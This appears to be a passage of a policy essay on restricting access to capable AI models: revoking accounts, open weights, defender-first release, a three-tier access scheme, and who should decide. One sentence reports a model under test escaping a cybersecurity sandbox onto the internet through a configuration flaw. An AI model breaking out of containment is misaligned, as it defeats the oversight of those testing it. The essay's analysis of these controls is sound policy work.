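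A month is a short time to judge by, and criminals don't announce most of their successes. But a disclosure usually means somebody is fixing the flaw, so a rise in disclosures is poor evidence of a rise in damage. The evidence so far fits Lambert's picture of a costly acceleration better than predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show that stronger models will be as manageable.

A few extra months help defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can send out a fix in days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to test and manufacture. However, a biological attacker also needs materials and equipment, so governments can control access to materials by regulating companies that make DNA to order. This works equally well whether the attacker's instructions came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

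### 5. Control after delivery

An AI answer normally arrives as plain text that can be read without a licence, so the developer can't revoke access to it as the owner of a rights-managed document can. Sending the answer in a protected format would achieve little, because an exploit has to run on the user's machine to be useful, and the user could photograph written instructions from the screen.

The developer can, however, refuse to give the next answer. How much this helps depends on how much the attacker still needs. If the developer closes the criminal's account after the model has explained the flaw but before the exploit works, the criminal has a useful lead but a lot of work left. A ban an hour later might be pointless. Revocation helps most against long projects, such as an AI agent's attack on a large network, and least when one answer is enough.

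The account's history can help even after the model has given the harmful answer. Anthropic notified the victims of the espionage campaign it discovered in 2025. Similarly, a developer that finds the exploit in the criminal's history could warn the shop, and the exploit would stop working once the engineer fixed the flaw. Such a warning partly makes up for the missing licence. Warnings help because software can be repaired, but there is rarely a comparable fix when the answer describes how to make a pathogen.

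Once a model's weights are published, anyone who downloads them can generate answers without going back to the developer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the developer of a hosted model can do after release, including monitoring its use, limiting the number of requests, revoking access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

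Checks on users also don't prevent misbehaviour by the model itself. For example, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how a model under test got onto the internet through a configuration flaw.

### How long should restrictions last?

People who accept some form of access control disagree about how long it should last. Under defender-first release, the developer gives a new model first to those who protect important systems, then to everyone else once those defenders have had time to prepare. Project Glasswing is the closest example so far, although Anthropic still restricted exploit writing when it released a public model two months later.

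This approach suits cybersecurity because defenders can use the time to fix flaws for good. It also suits the short lead that closed developers have over open-weight ones. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, criminals can use that instead, and the restriction increasingly falls on honest customers who would rather use the hosted model.

It is hard to decide when defenders are ready, because many organisations install fixes slowly and a stronger model may arrive before they have finished preparing for the last one. Publishing open weights should also require much stronger evidence of safety than opening access to a hosted model, because a developer can restrict a hosted model again but cannot recall published weights.

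Toh and Jain want three lasting tiers of access. The first, for learning, would contain deliberately limited models that anyone could download and use anonymously. The second, for research and business, would require more identification as models become more capable. The third, for the most capable systems, would be open only to vetted organisations, and the weights of those systems would never be public.

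Four scores determine a system's tier: its capability (*C*), how independently it acts (*A*), how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it (*D*), and its declared purpose and safety record (*S*). Each score points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

*T* = max{*T*(*C*), *T*(*A*), *T*(*D*), *T*(*S*)}

A programming assistant well below the frontier would fall in tier 2 on capability alone, but its independence could put it in tier 3 if it can work for days with authority to change a company's systems. This rule works like a criteria-based algorithm in zero trust, so a developer couldn't get a dangerous model into the first tier by calling it educational.

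The rule is cautious, but it gives little weight to what people outside the tier lose. The proposal sets no date or condition for opening the top tier once defenders have prepared, so a restriction could outlast its purpose. Toh and Jain admit that weights leak and that some developers will publish anyway. They expect their scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive without ending it.

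A third option is to give everyone broad access to hosted models and monitor accounts for misuse. The shop's engineer and independent researchers could then get help without accreditation. However, some attackers will succeed before the developer notices them. That risk is acceptable for harms that need many requests and that victims can recover from, such as most fraud, but it would be reckless to accept it for help with a biological weapon.

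Supporters of open weights are willing to give up the monitoring too. Lambert thinks open models provide balance between attackers and defenders, and Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check their own software. Both arguments are reasonable when applied to defenders who can't pass a developer's vetting.

The right policy depends on the case. Broad access with monitoring is a sensible default. Giving defenders early access is worth the drawbacks when a new model can find flaws faster than companies can fix them. Long-term access tiers are easiest to justify for the small part of biology where one leaked answer could be catastrophic and no fix would follow.

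### Who should decide

At present developers mostly decide for themselves. They know their models best and can act within hours, but they profit from selling access and have competitors to keep up with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many developers wrote that they "may consider" a step as important as pausing development, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audits. The scores rate documents, so actual practice could be better or worse, but outsiders have little other evidence.

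The evidence behind an access decision can also be thin. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model was unlikely to replace the rare expertise needed to create a new biological or chemical weapon. That conclusion was probably correct, but it relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic reported no outside check of it.

Governments have more authority and sometimes better information about applicants, but they also have national interests, as foreign defenders found while they waited for Mythos. According to InternetUA, China's proposed export controls would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. If the US and China both treat cyber models as strategic goods, a hospital in a country with no leading developer may have to depend on one of them.

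Toh and Jain would give the decision to independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, using criteria from an international standards body. They compare this body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers communicate. The comparison is optimistic, because companies follow internet standards so that their products will work with other companies' products, whereas an AI developer that ignores access rules may gain customers. An international body would need governments to enforce its decisions, and those governments would have to agree on them.

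Restricting the strongest models concentrates power, no matter who decides on the restrictions. A developer that withholds a model from the public can keep using it for its own research, so its staff may work with capabilities that outsiders can't examine. If a model is too dangerous for careful customers, somebody outside the company should ask whether it is safe for unrestricted use inside. Releasing model weights openly only partly solves this, because most people can't afford the computing power to run the largest models on a useful scale.

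Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for models that people can own rather than rent. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with an app that works without a phone signal. Access tiers need not threaten either project, since neither depends on a model that can break into computer networks. Tiers are a greater threat to a foreign electric utility or a small security firm, which may need the most capable model to find the flaws an attacker would find.

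Shutting out such users also makes access controls less effective. A country that can't get reliable access to American models has a good reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models or fund its own, and each new developer may publish its weights. Developers that restrict access could reduce this pressure by publishing their criteria, explaining refusals, letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company, and letting foreign regulators vouch for organisations they know well.
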